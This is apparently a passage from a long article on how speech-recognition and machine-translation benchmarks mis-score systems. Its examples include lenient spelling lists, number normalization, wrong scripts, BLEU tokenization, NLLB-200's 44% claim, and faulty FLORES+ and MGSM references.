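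Researchers can check for this kind of favouritism. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor and colleagues drafted a reference for English dictations from places where several systems agreed on what the speaker had said, and a listener accepted or rejected each proposed change. They then rebuilt the reference eleven times, each time leaving out the changes that depended on one particular system. When they scored each system on the version made without its help, its error rate rose by at most 0.3 points. With stricter rules for proposing changes, the largest rise was 1.2 points, and the order of the top three set-ups was not stable. Bhogale and colleagues could run the same check by removing the variants that only Gemini supplied.

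The OIWER paper also reports no test of whether its score accepts wrong words. Pattnayak (2026), in *SN-WER*, ran such a test on a different lenient score, which converts text in different scripts into a single script. Replacing 20–30% of the words in the outputs with wrong ones raised ordinary WER by an average of 10.9 points and the lenient score by 11.9, so the lenient score still detected errors. Repeating the experiment on OIWER, with substitutes that differ from the right word by one vowel sign, would resolve most of the doubt about whether it is too lenient.

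### Voice of India and Vimarsha

Two later benchmarks adopted OIWER. They are useful refinements, but they provide only weak independent endorsement because both teams overlap with Bhogale and colleagues.

*Voice of India* scores 14 systems on 536 hours of telephone conversation. Its team gave Gemini 3 Flash the reference and every system's output and asked it to list all valid substitutions, then asked it to remove any that changed the meaning. The team also looked for words missing from the list that at least four of the eight best systems agreed on. Where those words differed in meaning from the reference, human reviewers listened and added them if the audio was ambiguous. Half-finished words became optional. These steps are sensible, but they let the tested systems influence which answers count as correct, and mistakes that several systems share are more likely to be accepted. Gemini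 3 Flash was again used in the scoring while being tested itself, though its results were far from the best. Sarvam Audio, Sarvam's newer system, had the lowest error rate in 13 of the 15 languages, and Gemini 3 Pro was best in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. The team reports that rankings were more stable with the lists than with a single reference.

Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, moved away from variants written by a language model because of the risk of "hallucinated forms". They collected candidate spellings from the outputs of several strong recognizers, and 133 annotators checked them in two rounds, using web searches as evidence that people use a form. The lists averaged 1.5 forms per word, compared with about 2.4 across the earlier benchmark. The two benchmarks use different speech, so this doesn't prove that the earlier lists were padded, but it's what one would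 expect if Gemini had proposed spellings that nobody uses. The drawback is that the spellings of the systems that supplied candidates are considered first. Two of the paper's authors work at Sarvam AI, and the benchmark scores two Sarvam systems, though IndicConformer beat both.

*Vimarsha* also compares error rates on easy and difficult audio. The best systems had error rates of roughly 10–15% on recordings made under controlled conditions and 27–34% on difficult clips from internet videos. Amazon's system rose from 12.2% to 36.8%. Easy audio can therefore make a system look better by more than strict spelling makes it look worse, and a benchmark can have both faults at once.

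### Digits and words

Number formats cause the same problem in languages with settled spelling. Kacprzak and Fraś (September 2026) show that the size of the effect depends on the language. After basic cleaning, the year 1984 written out in words is one word in German, three in English, four in Polish, five in Spanish and six in French. If the reference has words and the system writes "1984", a French system that recognizes the year correctly gets six errors, while a German system gets one.

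Whisper's English normalizer can add errors of its own, as with the clock time and the list of numbers described earlier. Kacprzak and Fraś give more examples of transcripts that any reader would accept:

| Reference | What the output has instead | What the scorer compares after normalizing | WER (errors / reference words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is at 10 am. | "10 a.m." | "10 am" with "10 a m" | 2/6 = 33% |
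| Width is 0.01 mm. | "one hundredth millimeter" | "0.01" with "100th of a millimeter" | 4/3 = 133% |
| One hundred, two, one, one. | "100, 2, 1, 1." | "10211" with "100 2 one one" | 4/1 = 400% |

The paper prints 29% for the first row, which is two errors divided by the seven words of the output, but WER divides by the six words of the reference. In the second row, the normalizer deletes "mm", treating it as a hum. In the third, it removes the commas before it looks for numbers, so four numbers run together into one. For Polish, Kacprzak and Fraś wrote their own normalizer, which converts numbers before removing punctuation.

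Normalization has to run on both texts. Two correct Polish transcripts, one with numbers written as digits and the other with numbers written as words, differed by 2.2%. The gap grew to 2.9% when Kacprzak and Fraś normalized only the transcript with digits, shrank to 0.7% when they normalized only the one with words, and fell to zero when they normalized both.

On real systems, the effect was largest on the parliamentary recordings. Normalizing the numbers in both the reference and the system output lowered Whisper's WER from 15.3% to 13.3% and that of Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 from 17.5% to 15.5%. Many systems that researchers rank against each other differ by less than two points. On Polish speeches from the European Parliament, Whisper and Canary were nearly tied before normalization, at 7.85% and 7.95%. Afterwards Whisper led by half a point, probably because Canary had already written most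 numbers there as words, like the reference, so normalization helped it less.

Prompting Whisper to write numbers as words seemed to help on English speeches, but once numbers were normalized, Whisper did better without the prompt. The same thing happened in Polish. Before normalization, the error rate was 7.52% with the prompt and 7.85% without it. Afterwards, it was 7.23% with the prompt and 6.97% without it. On the parliamentary recordings, though, the prompted version still led by 0.8 points after normalization, partly because Whisper without the prompt wrote some numbers as Roman numerals, such as "XXVIII" for the 28th sitting of parliament.

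The effect of strict scoring on a ranking depends on how far apart the systems are. Mansoor and colleagues, at the start-up heylemon.ai, found that number formatting caused at least 16% of one OpenAI system's errors on English dictation, and around 5% for several others. But when they rescored everything with Whisper's English normalizer, the order of the systems hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). They left numbers unconverted in their main results because someone dictating an email has to fix "seven" by hand if they wanted "7".

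### The right words in the wrong script

A system can also recognize the speech but write it in a different alphabet from the reference, so that every word counts as wrong. This happened in Asadpour's test on Garrusi Kurdish, when he converted a system's output to another script and rescored it against the unchanged reference. Pattnayak proposes Script-Normalized WER, which transliterates both reference and output into the benchmark's script before counting errors. On FLEURS recordings in five Indian languages, this lowered the average error rate of Whisper's large model from 70% to 64% and that of Meta's MMS from 32% to 30%. The ranking didn't change, and most of Whisper's errors had nothing to do with script.

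Pattnayak recommends the score as a companion to WER for uses such as search, where the script makes no difference, but the script does matter for captions. Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, tested 100 combinations of model and language and found 21 in which less than a tenth of the output was in the right script. Whisper's large-v2 model wrote nearly all its Bengali in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, so Bengali readers who don't know Devanagari can't use the output. Urdu is a subtler case because spoken Urdu and Hindi are so close. Three of the dictation systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested wrote most of their Urdu clips in Devanagari. Those transcripts might be fine for a reader in Delhi, but a reader in Lahore couldn't use them.

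### Arabic letters, and where to draw the line

Arabic is the best case for merging letters. The letter alef can have a small sign called a hamza above or below it (أ, إ), but in everyday text writers often leave it off (ا). They also mix up certain word endings, such as ة (ta marbuta) with ه, and ى with ي. Readers barely notice these differences. *SHAMS* (2026), a benchmark for Levantine Arabic, describes merging such letters as the default in most Arabic language processing.

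In *What Is in a WER?*, Saifuddin Hamed measured how much strict scoring raises error rates for Sudanese Arabic, which has no standard spelling. Merging letter variants and attaching the word for "and" (و) to the word after it cut the error rates of three models trained on Sudanese speech by 10.8–12.7 points, and those of Whisper versions without that training by 4.9–7.1 points. The trained models had learned to write hamzas and a separate "and", as their training transcripts did, while the people who transcribed the test set mostly did neither. Strict scoring counted these spelling differences as errors, just like misheard words. One of the trained models was 5.2 points behind Whisper large-v3 without Sudanese training before these changes and 0.4 points ahead after them, although neither difference was statistically significant.

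On a test set with the same spelling habits as the training data, merging made little difference to the trained models, and attaching "and" slightly raised their WER (from 41.9% to 43.5% for the best one). Those models already wrote "and" as a separate word, as the reference did. Attaching it left fewer words in the reference, so each remaining error raised the WER by more.

Arabic benchmarks don't agree on which letters to merge:

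- *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026), on Saudi and Gulf Arabic, merges alef, ta marbuta and hamza forms but counts digits against number words as an error.
- QCRI's *ASR Leaderboard*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, merges the forms of alef and lists no step for ta marbuta.
- *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (2026) deliberately merges neither hamza forms nor ta marbuta, so as to judge each company's raw output, and accepts that WER then penalizes variants that a working product would treat as identical.

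Given the size of the Sudanese effect, nobody should compare an error rate from one of these with an error rate from another.

Merging the endings removes some real distinctions between words. مكتبة means "library" and مكتبه means "his desk". على means "on" and علي is the name Ali. A scorer that merges the endings won't detect when a system confuses these words. Readers of informal Arabic routinely cope with the ambiguity, which is a good reason to merge the endings when scoring everyday speech, but not when scoring a system that writes textbooks.

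Automatic rules can also ignore real differences. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) built a scorer that joins neighbouring words whenever the result matches the other text, so that "pass book" equals "passbook" without a list of such pairs. This lowered the average WER over 52 languages from 27.7% to 25.3%, with much larger drops in some languages. They acknowledge that the scorer also ignores the difference between "setup" and "set up".

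Penalties can also vary with the severity of the error. *LASER* (Parulekar and Jyothi, 2025) has a language model deduct nothing for accepted spellings, half a point for small slips that leave the meaning intact, and a full point for errors that change it. For 172 Hindi sentences, the scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.94 with those of people who followed the same instructions. In one case where they disagreed, the speaker had used the English-derived word for Russia, रशिया, and the recognizer wrote the Hindi word, रूस. The human scorers deducted half a point and Gemini deducted nothing, although the speaker never said that word. The instructions also waive any penalty for misspelled names, which the people named might object to.

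The rule that fits these cases is to merge only the forms that readers of a language treat as the same. Under this rule, a scorer would accept both spellings of "beautiful" and the bare alef, but would not delete Hindi vowel signs. Ta marbuta is a borderline case, because people who swap the letters in a text message would still mark the swap wrong in a school essay. For such cases, Hamed's practice of publishing the error rate with and without merging, along with the merging code, seems safest.

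## Do machine translation scores have the same problem?

BLEU counts matching words and word sequences, so a translation's score depends on where the scorer cuts the text into words. Researchers call this step tokenization and the pieces tokens. Suppose the reference is "The well-known doctor arrived at nine." and a system writes "The well-known doctor arrived at ten." A scorer could cut these sentences in at least three reasonable ways:

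| Where the scorer cuts | Tokens per sentence | Matching single tokens, pairs, triples and fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| At spaces | 6 | 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 | 76 |
| At spaces and before the full stop | 7 | 6/7, 4/6, 3/5, 2/4 | 64 |
| At spaces, before the full stop and around the hyphen | 9 | 8/9, 6/8, 5/7, 4/6 | 75 |

The translation has the same single mistake in every row. Splitting off the full stop adds one correct token, but "ten" is then no longer the last token, so it spoils two pairs of tokens instead of one. Splitting "well-known" adds correct tokens at the front and makes up most of the loss.

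The effect is smaller on a whole test set, but it can still be larger than the gains researchers report for new methods. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition with three common tokenization schemes. Across 12 directions between English and six other languages, the highest and lowest scores differed by about one point on average. For German to English the gap was 1.8 points, from 31.2 to 33.0. No fixed correction can remove these gaps, because WMT's official scheme gave the highest of the three scores for English to German and the lowest for English to Russian.

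Other settings also affect the score. Ignoring capital letters raised the German-to-English score from 33.0 to 34.2. Adding a second human reference raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25, because the output could then match either reference.

Post also tested a mistake like the one in Whisper's normalizer. Older translation systems had a limited vocabulary and replaced rare words with a placeholder meaning "unknown". If a researcher does the same to the reference, two different rare words become identical, and a system that writes the wrong surname can get credit for it. Replacing rare words in the reference raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. The case was hypothetical, but Post admits to an early scoring workflow that altered the references and shifted scores by half a point.

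### sacreBLEU and its signature

Post tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used and could not tell for four of them. Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that removes the researcher's choice of settings. It accepts ordinary text, downloads the references, splits both texts into tokens by its own rules, and prints a short string of codes, called a signature, next to the score.

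The signature in Post's example records that scoring is case-sensitive, the direction is English to German, and there is one reference translation. It also gives the method for handling sequence lengths with no matches, the test set (WMT's from 2014), the tokenizer (WMT's own, called "13a") and the program's version. The year alone doesn't identify the test set, because WMT released two versions of its 2014 English–German set, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

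Two scores with identical signatures are comparable, so the tool helps only when researchers report the signature. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a survey of 769 papers, found that they often left it out.

The standard tokenizer does not have to be the best one for each language. *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020), a guide for researchers, points out that the most accurate tokenizer may not produce the scores that agree best with human judgement, and that everyone would have to use the same one anyway. This is a fair point when comparing systems in one language, but less so when comparing scores between languages, because a tokenizer can suit some languages better than others.

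*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, compares BLEU scores for the same translations from English into 11 Indian languages, computed with the 13a tokenizer and with one made for Indian languages. The Indian tokenizer raised BLEU by 1.8 to 3.8 points in Assamese, Bengali, Hindi, Odia and Punjabi, and by 0 to 1.2 points in the other six. A likely reason is the danda (।), the vertical stroke that ends a sentence in the first five languages. The 13a tokenizer leaves it attached to the last word, but splits off the Western full stop that the other six mostly use.

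Comparing scores from different tokenizers would have made Meta's model, NLLB-200, look tied with an earlier system, IndicTrans, in English-to-Hindi translation. IndicTrans had scored 34.5 with the Indian tokenizer. NLLB-200 scored 34.6 with the 13a tokenizer but 36.7 with the Indian one. Costa-jussà and colleagues printed both figures, so readers can compare the two systems using the same tokenizer.

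### How Meta arrived at 44%

The paper is better known for the claim in its abstract that NLLB-200 improved BLEU by 44% over the previous state of the art. Meta AI announced the model in 2022 as "an important breakthrough".

The 44% comes from FLORES-101, a test set in which translators put the same sentences from Wikimedia sites into 101 languages. The set can test translation from any of these languages into any other, which gives 10,100 directions. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared NLLB-200 with DeltaLM, a research model from Microsoft, and took DeltaLM's scores from a public leaderboard. The metric was spBLEU, a version of BLEU that uses one tokenizer to split text in all the languages into word fragments.

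| Directions | Number | DeltaLM | NLLB-200 | Gain (points) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 100 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 7.4 | 28 |
| Into English | 100 | 33.2 | 41.2 | 8.0 | 24 |
| Between two other languages | 9,900 | 16.4 | 23.7 | 7.3 | 45 |
| All | 10,100 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 7.3 | 44 |

According to the paper, every spBLEU score in this comparison uses the same tokenizer, so a tokenization mismatch does not explain the gain. The problem lies more in how people interpret the 44% figure.

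Pairs without English make up 98% of the average, so the headline figure mostly reflects directions like Icelandic to Zulu. The gain for translation to or from English was about a quarter. Percentage gains are also larger where the starting score is lower. Translation into English gained the most points but had the smallest percentage gain.

The size of the gain also depends on which system is used for comparison. On 87 languages, NLLB-200 scored 25.5 against 18.6 for DeepNet, another research model, a gain of 37%. On 102 directions involving languages with little training data, it scored 35.8 against 34.1 for Google Translate, a gain of 5%, and it was behind Google when translating out of English. Costa-jussà and colleagues call the Google comparison approximate because outsiders know little about Google's system. But a person choosing a translation tool in 2022 would have cared more about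 Google than about DeltaLM.

NLLB-200's lead on FLORES did not carry over to every test set from other sources. On a collection of African news, it beat the best earlier model in 14 of 26 translation directions. This was a hard test for NLLB-200, because the earlier model had extra training on the same collection.

Professional translators also rated NLLB-200's output in 51 directions, giving it an average of 4.22 on a five-point scale. The only other system they rated was a smaller Meta model, which got 3.66. The ratings therefore confirm that NLLB-200 was good, but they don't test the claimed 44% improvement.

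*Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) is a version of the work published in *Nature*, and the 44% figure is still repeated. *NLLB*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy website, mentions an evaluation on 40,000 translations and "an average of 44% improvement in translation quality", without mentioning BLEU. The 40,000 translation directions belong to the larger FLORES-200 test set, where NLLB-200 averaged 17.5 spBLEU and there was no earlier system to compare it with. A 44% higher BLEU score also doesn't mean that translations are 44% better, because equal increases in BLEU don't necessarily correspond to equal increases in quality.

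### The English-to-Kazakh score

The paper also compares NLLB-200 with earlier systems on WMT's news test sets, but the 44% figure does not depend on this comparison. A developer of open-source translation software later reran some of these tests and concluded that Meta had used the wrong test sets for translation from English into several languages.

Since 2019, WMT has released different texts for the two directions of a language pair. The English-to-Kazakh set starts from English news that a translator put into Kazakh, and the Kazakh-to-English set starts from Kazakh news. Running the Kazakh-to-English set backwards gives an English-to-Kazakh score, but on different sentences from the ones earlier systems translated.

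| From English to | Paper (NLLB-200, 54.5 billion parameters) | Rerun (NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters) | Best earlier result, according to the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 34.8 | 12.0 | 16.9 |
| Lithuanian | 37.0 | 16.9 | 20.1 |
| Russian | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| Chinese | 33.9 | 25.6 | 42.4 |
| Finnish | 27.7 | 25.1 | 27.4 |
| Gujarati | 17.6 | 27.1 | 28.2 |

The rerun used a much smaller model than the paper did, so part of each gap is due to model size rather than the test sets. Other comparisons of the same two models suggest how large that part is. When translating these six languages into English, the large model was ahead by 0.7 points on average and by at most 2.6. When translating from English into Czech, Estonian and Turkish, on older test sets that the developer did not dispute, it was ahead by 2.1 to 3.4 points. Model size could therefore explain the whole gap in Finnish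 but only a small part of the 22.8 points in Kazakh or the 20.1 in Lithuanian.

In Gujarati, the paper's score was 9.5 points lower. The suspected mistake would have understated Meta's result there, so it looks accidental. The lower score also fits the explanation, since a different set of sentences can be easier or harder.

Costa-jussà and colleagues observe that translation into English generally scores much higher than translation out of it. Their own WMT results show the reverse for Kazakh, Lithuanian and Russian, which is a warning sign. Kazakh, for example, scores 34.8 out of English and 30.2 into English.

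The doubtful scores matter for the paper's conclusion that, on WMT, NLLB-200 was about 1.9 points better than leading earlier work when translating from English. A plain average over the 15 languages in the paper's results gives a lead of 1.5 points. Without Kazakh and Lithuanian, NLLB-200 is 1.3 points behind.

The rerun also had an error at first, because the developer put the source-language tag at the wrong end of the input, as a popular software library did. The developer corrected the scores in March 2023. The last version of Meta's preprint, from August 2022, still gives 34.8 for Kazakh and 37.0 for Lithuanian.

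### Averages across languages

Even with the right test sets and one tokenizer, an average over many languages assumes that a point means the same thing in each. Suppose a metric takes off 0.02 for each serious error in German and 0.10 for each one in Lao. Two systems make four errors each:

| | Errors in German | Errors in Lao | German score | Lao score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
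| System B | 3 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

System B seems clearly better, although the two systems are equally good on average. These numbers are invented, but *XQ-MEval* (2026) found a real bias of this kind by building translations of equal quality in nine languages.

The team began with 102 English sentences from FLORES and their human translations into Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, inserted one serious error at a time into a correct translation by adding something, leaving something out, changing the meaning or leaving a phrase in English. Native speakers removed the unsuitable errors, and the team then put up to five non-overlapping errors into a single translation. MQM, a widely used human scoring scheme, deducts five points for each serious error in any language, so a Lao and a German translation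 with three such errors each should get the same score.

Nine automatic metrics gave scores that varied across the nine languages. The team measured this variation as the standard deviation of each metric's scores divided by their mean, which would be close to 0% for a fair metric.

| Metric | Spread with one error (%) | Spread with five errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| COMET | 2.5 | 7.6 |
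| COMET-KIWI-22 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| xCOMET | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| MetricX-23 | 22.8 | 24.0 |

For most of the metrics, the spread grew as the translations got worse, so the bias matters most in languages that systems translate badly. The table isn't a fair way to rank the metrics because it divides the spread by the mean score. MetricX gives a perfect translation zero and worse ones higher scores, so its mean is near zero for good translations, which makes its spread look large.

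Some of the spread may also come from the errors themselves. An omitted phrase can be a bigger share of the sentence in one language than in another, and BLEU scores should reflect that. The errors are artificial, and the four types cover 46.3% of the errors in existing human-scored data. Every translation is from English. The test also inherits any faults in FLORES. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues checked FLORES in four languages, including Japanese, and found in *Languages Still Left Behind* that many translations fall short of the promised quality.

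To correct the bias, XQ-MEval proposes standardizing the scores within each language before averaging. The scorer subtracts the language's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated from the artificial translations. The paper then tested how well the metrics ranked ten artificial systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. COMET's tau rose from 0.89 to 0.93 for systems and from 0.42 to 0.48 for single translations pooled across languages. These gains are small and come from the same kind of data that supplied the means, so the correction still needs testing on real systems.

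This also matters for the 44%. NLLB-200 and DeltaLM translated into the same languages, so a language that always scores a little low would lower both scores and leave the difference in points unchanged. But a language in which each error changes spBLEU more would still count for more in the average gain. Whether that raised or lowered NLLB-200's average gain depends on which languages improved most, which the overall average doesn't show.

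### Output in the wrong language

COMET is now routinely reported alongside BLEU, and sometimes in place of it. It is a neural network trained on human ratings. It uses the source, the output and the reference to predict how a person would rate the output, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Because it does not depend on exact word matches, it can give credit for a good paraphrase, which BLEU cannot.

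COMET's flexibility could be a weakness when a system answers in the wrong language. If a system that should translate into German repeats the English instead, its BLEU score falls almost to zero, because only names and numbers match. COMET builds on a network that represents sentences from many languages in a shared form, so an English sentence can look similar to a German one with the same meaning.

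The evidence that COMET misses such cases is indirect. *COMET-poly* (2025) describes versions of COMET that take additional input, such as another translation of the same sentence. Among the cases where the additional translation helped most, the researchers found outputs that copied the source, along with wrong numbers, unnecessary explanations and refusals to translate. Ordinary COMET had evidently misjudged these outputs. But the researchers picked out the most striking cases and give no rate, so it is unclear how often COMET misses copied sentences.

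XQ-MEval included phrases left in English but did not determine whether metrics penalize them as much as other errors. Reference-free metrics may be at greater risk because they compare the output only with the source, and a copied source matches exactly. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) uses both spBLEU and COMET on FLORES+, the current version of FLORES, so a low spBLEU score would expose a model that answered in the wrong language. On another benchmark, WMT24++, it relies on two reference-free metrics, which do not provide this check.

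COMET can also miss a reversal of meaning. In an example from *VakyArth* (2026), a test of how well language models handle context in Indian languages, a Malayalam speaker waiting at the back gate of a station tells a friend not to come there. Qwen3-32B translated this as "Come here". COMET gave the translation 0.78, and human raters gave it 1 out of 5. The example is one of four selected to show such disagreements, so it shows that they happen but not how often.

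Some researchers therefore check the output language separately. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) runs a language detector on each translation and subtracts the probability of the intended language from 1. For Tower-7B, a translation model, the result averaged 6.1% for translations into German and 10.4% for translations into Czech. The figure also rises when the detector is unsure, as it may be with Czech and its close relative Slovak, so it isn't the share of sentences in the wrong language.

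Language detectors also have gaps in coverage. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) lists 35 languages in its evaluation that COMET supports and 28 for which its detector was usable. Eight languages, including Hausa, Somali and Nepali, had COMET scores but no check that the output was in the right language.

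## What happens when the test questions or reference answers are wrong?

Every score described so far depends on the reference being right. Translators produce most multilingual tests from English texts, so mistakes accumulate in the non-English versions and make systems look worse in those languages than they are.

### Fifty sentences in four languages

FLORES+, the current version of the test set behind Meta's 44% claim, covers more than 200 languages. Its makers put the translations through several rounds of professional review and claimed a quality score above 90%. To check this, Taguchi and colleagues recruited one native speaker each of Japanese, Asante Twi (spoken in Ghana), South Azerbaijani and Jinghpaw (spoken in Kachin State, northern Myanmar). All four were fluent in English and had some translation experience. Each compared the first 50 sentences in their language with the English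 originals. The team stopped there because the English was so technical that the work went slowly.

| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Sentences with critical errors | Score by sentence (%) | Score by word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

A critical error makes a translation unfit for use. For example, in one English sentence police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement because traffic is building up, but in the Jinghpaw version the police tell people to organize the houses that blocked the way.

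The FLORES developers did not explain how they calculated their 90%, so Taguchi and colleagues had to define their own score. They gave a sentence 3 points if it was correct, 2 if it had a minor error, 1 for a major error and 0 for a critical one, then divided the total by the maximum possible. The Jinghpaw result comes from 1 correct sentence, 21 with minor errors, 15 with major errors and 13 with critical errors, which gives (3 + 42 + 15) / 150 = 40%. On this formula, a set reaches 90% if 70% of its sentences are correct and the rest have only minor errors.

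The paper also gives a more lenient score, which subtracts 1, 5 or 10 points per error according to severity and divides by the number of words. A 20-word sentence with one major error then loses 25% of its credit instead of 67%. Asante Twi scores 94% this way, which is above the claimed standard, while Jinghpaw falls below the standard on either formula. Nobody outside the FLORES team knows what the team originally promised, so it's unclear whether the Asante Twi translations fall short of it.

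The count of correct sentences is the more reliable evidence. If the 50 Jinghpaw sentences were a random sample, the share of correct sentences in the whole set would very likely be below 11%. But they were the first 50, and neighbouring sentences may share a topic or a translator, so they may not represent the whole set.

Each language had only one checker, so mistakes also cannot be told apart from preferences. The South Azerbaijani checker found spelling errors in 29 sentences and objected in particular to a missing invisible character that keeps a vowel from looking like an "h". Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that spelling varies in modern South Azerbaijani. The same checker wanted the name of a racing car, Black Beauty, spelled out by sound, but the translator had translated its meaning. A second checker might have accepted some of these sentences. The Japanese counts are inconsistent,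 with 34 sentences counted as correct and only 16 as having any error, but 25 as containing untranslated text. One of these figures must be wrong or count something other than sentences.

Some problems arise because the English text uses terms that the target language lacks. The Jinghpaw checker knew of no widely accepted word for a "net point" in tennis or a "pit stop" in motor racing. Jinghpaw also has no native word for "spring", because Kachin State does not have four seasons. A careful translator has to invent wording for such terms, and a system that invents different wording loses points.

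### A score for copying names

Taguchi and colleagues noticed that FLORES+ sentences contain many names, which often stay the same in translation, so they tested whether a system could earn credit just by copying them. They had GPT-4o pick out the names in each English sentence and used only those names as the "translation", adding the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid BLEU's penalty for short output. They then scored the results for the languages that use the Latin alphabet.

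The average BLEU score was 0.29 out of 100, because the team used sacreBLEU, which reports scores from 0 to 100. If 0.29 were a fraction, it would equal 29 out of 100 and beat the 24.0 that NLLB-200 averaged on FLORES-101. The outputs confirm the lower reading. Each contained 50 filler words, so a score near 29 would need about 20 matching name words per sentence, and many whole sentences are no longer than that.

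Real systems in the same paper score between 9.7 and 14.0 on Jinghpaw before any extra training, so 0.29 is about 2–3% of a weak system's score and hardly matters by itself. BLEU gives a little credit for any shared word, though Taguchi and colleagues treat any score above zero as a warning.

The experiment doesn't settle how much names matter, however, because the filler words lower the score. In a real translation, a copied name also helps complete matching pairs and triples of words. A better test would remove the names from the references and from real systems' outputs and measure how far the scores fall.

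### Jinghpaw systems that got better and scored worse

For the other experiment, Taguchi and colleagues gave two small versions of Meta's NLLB model extra training in Jinghpaw. The material was 38,113 sentences of folktales and other stories, 3,151 example sentences from a dictionary, and 121,081 sentence pairs from Meta's own training data that survived a filter. They tested the models on FLORES+, on stories they had held back, and on a new set of 222 lines of dialogue from a Jinghpaw reader. These are the BLEU scores for the smaller model:

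| Direction | Training | Stories | FLORES+ | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw to English | Original model | 2.3 | 12.8 | 17.4 |
| Jinghpaw to English | With extra training | 12.9 | 6.9 | 23.4 |
| English to Jinghpaw | Original model | 3.7 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| English to Jinghpaw | With extra training | 11.4 | 3.9 | 21.2 |

A developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have rejected the retrained model. Taguchi and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not reflect real use, and they question what a good score means when nearly all the reference translations they checked contain errors.

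The result is real, but it has more than one possible cause. In translation from Jinghpaw, the references are the original English sentences, so they can't be mistranslations, yet the FLORES+ score still fell by nearly half. Faulty Jinghpaw input may explain part of the drop. The change of subject probably explains a good deal too, since a model that has just been trained on folktales will be worse at translating text about tennis and politics, even if the test has no errors. The new test also isn't entirely neutral, because Keita Kurabe, one of the paper's authors, compiled the stories, the dictionary and the dialogues. The retrained model had therefore learned the spelling and style of the person who prepared the test.

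Scoring the same systems before and after a test is corrected separates these causes better. Öktem, Farhi and colleagues (2025) did this for Standard Moroccan Tamazight, an official language of Morocco, in *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets*. Expert linguists changed 36% of its sentences in FLORES+, correcting mistranslations and spelling and replacing Arabic or French loanwords that have Tamazight equivalents. The team then compared systems on the old and new versions using chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 based mostly on shared character sequences.

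The corrections raised the average score by only 0.14 points for translation into Tamazight and 0.23 points for translation out of it, and they did not change the order of the ready-made systems. Most corrections were small. In the sentences the linguists changed, about a fifth of the distinct words differed. The systems were also weak, with BLEU scores below 10 into Tamazight, and a system that gets most words wrong gains little when one word of the reference improves. Two models that the team had trained on its own corrected text gained about 0.2 points into Tamazight, compared with about 0.1 for the ready-made systems, presumably because they had learned the same conventions as the people who corrected the test.

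The Tamazight case suggests that a test set can have a high share of faulty sentences without a large error in the score. Jinghpaw may be different, with 13 critical errors in 50 sentences, but nobody has published scores on a corrected Jinghpaw set.

### The French mathematics gap

When each test question has one right answer, a single wrong word can lose a model the whole point. MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 English word problems with whole-number answers, which professional translators put into ten other languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven language models on it at Google, using a public scoring script from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French. It solved 95.2% in Swahili, although models have far less Swahili text to learn from.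 Other models also did unexpectedly badly in French.

Part of the gap came from the script, which worked like this:

1. It kept only the text after the word for "answer" in the language of the question.
2. It deleted all commas.
3. It took the last number it found, treating a full stop as a decimal point.
4. It dropped any zeros at the end of a decimal.

The script correctly reads the English "2,000" as 2000. A model that answers in French may write "2.000", which the script reads as a decimal and shortens to 2. The script also fails on "2 000", with the space that French style guides prefer, because it takes the last number it finds, which is "000".

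Peter and colleagues wrote a replacement that takes the last run of digits, dots, commas and spaces, drops a final ".00" or ",00", and deletes the remaining punctuation. It would misread "60.0" as 600. They say it works here because every answer is a whole number, and they advise against reusing it elsewhere without changes.

The rest of the gap came from mistranslated questions. One English problem prices a glass at $5 and "every second glass" at 60% of that. The German translation says "each additional glass". For four glasses, the English price is 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = $16 and the German price is 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = $14, so a model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong. Other German versions asked how many girls were in the girl scouts instead of how many were not, and changed "5 less" to "5 times less".

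The paper's full results show what each repair did for French:

| Model | Original (%) | New number reading only (%) | Corrected questions only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

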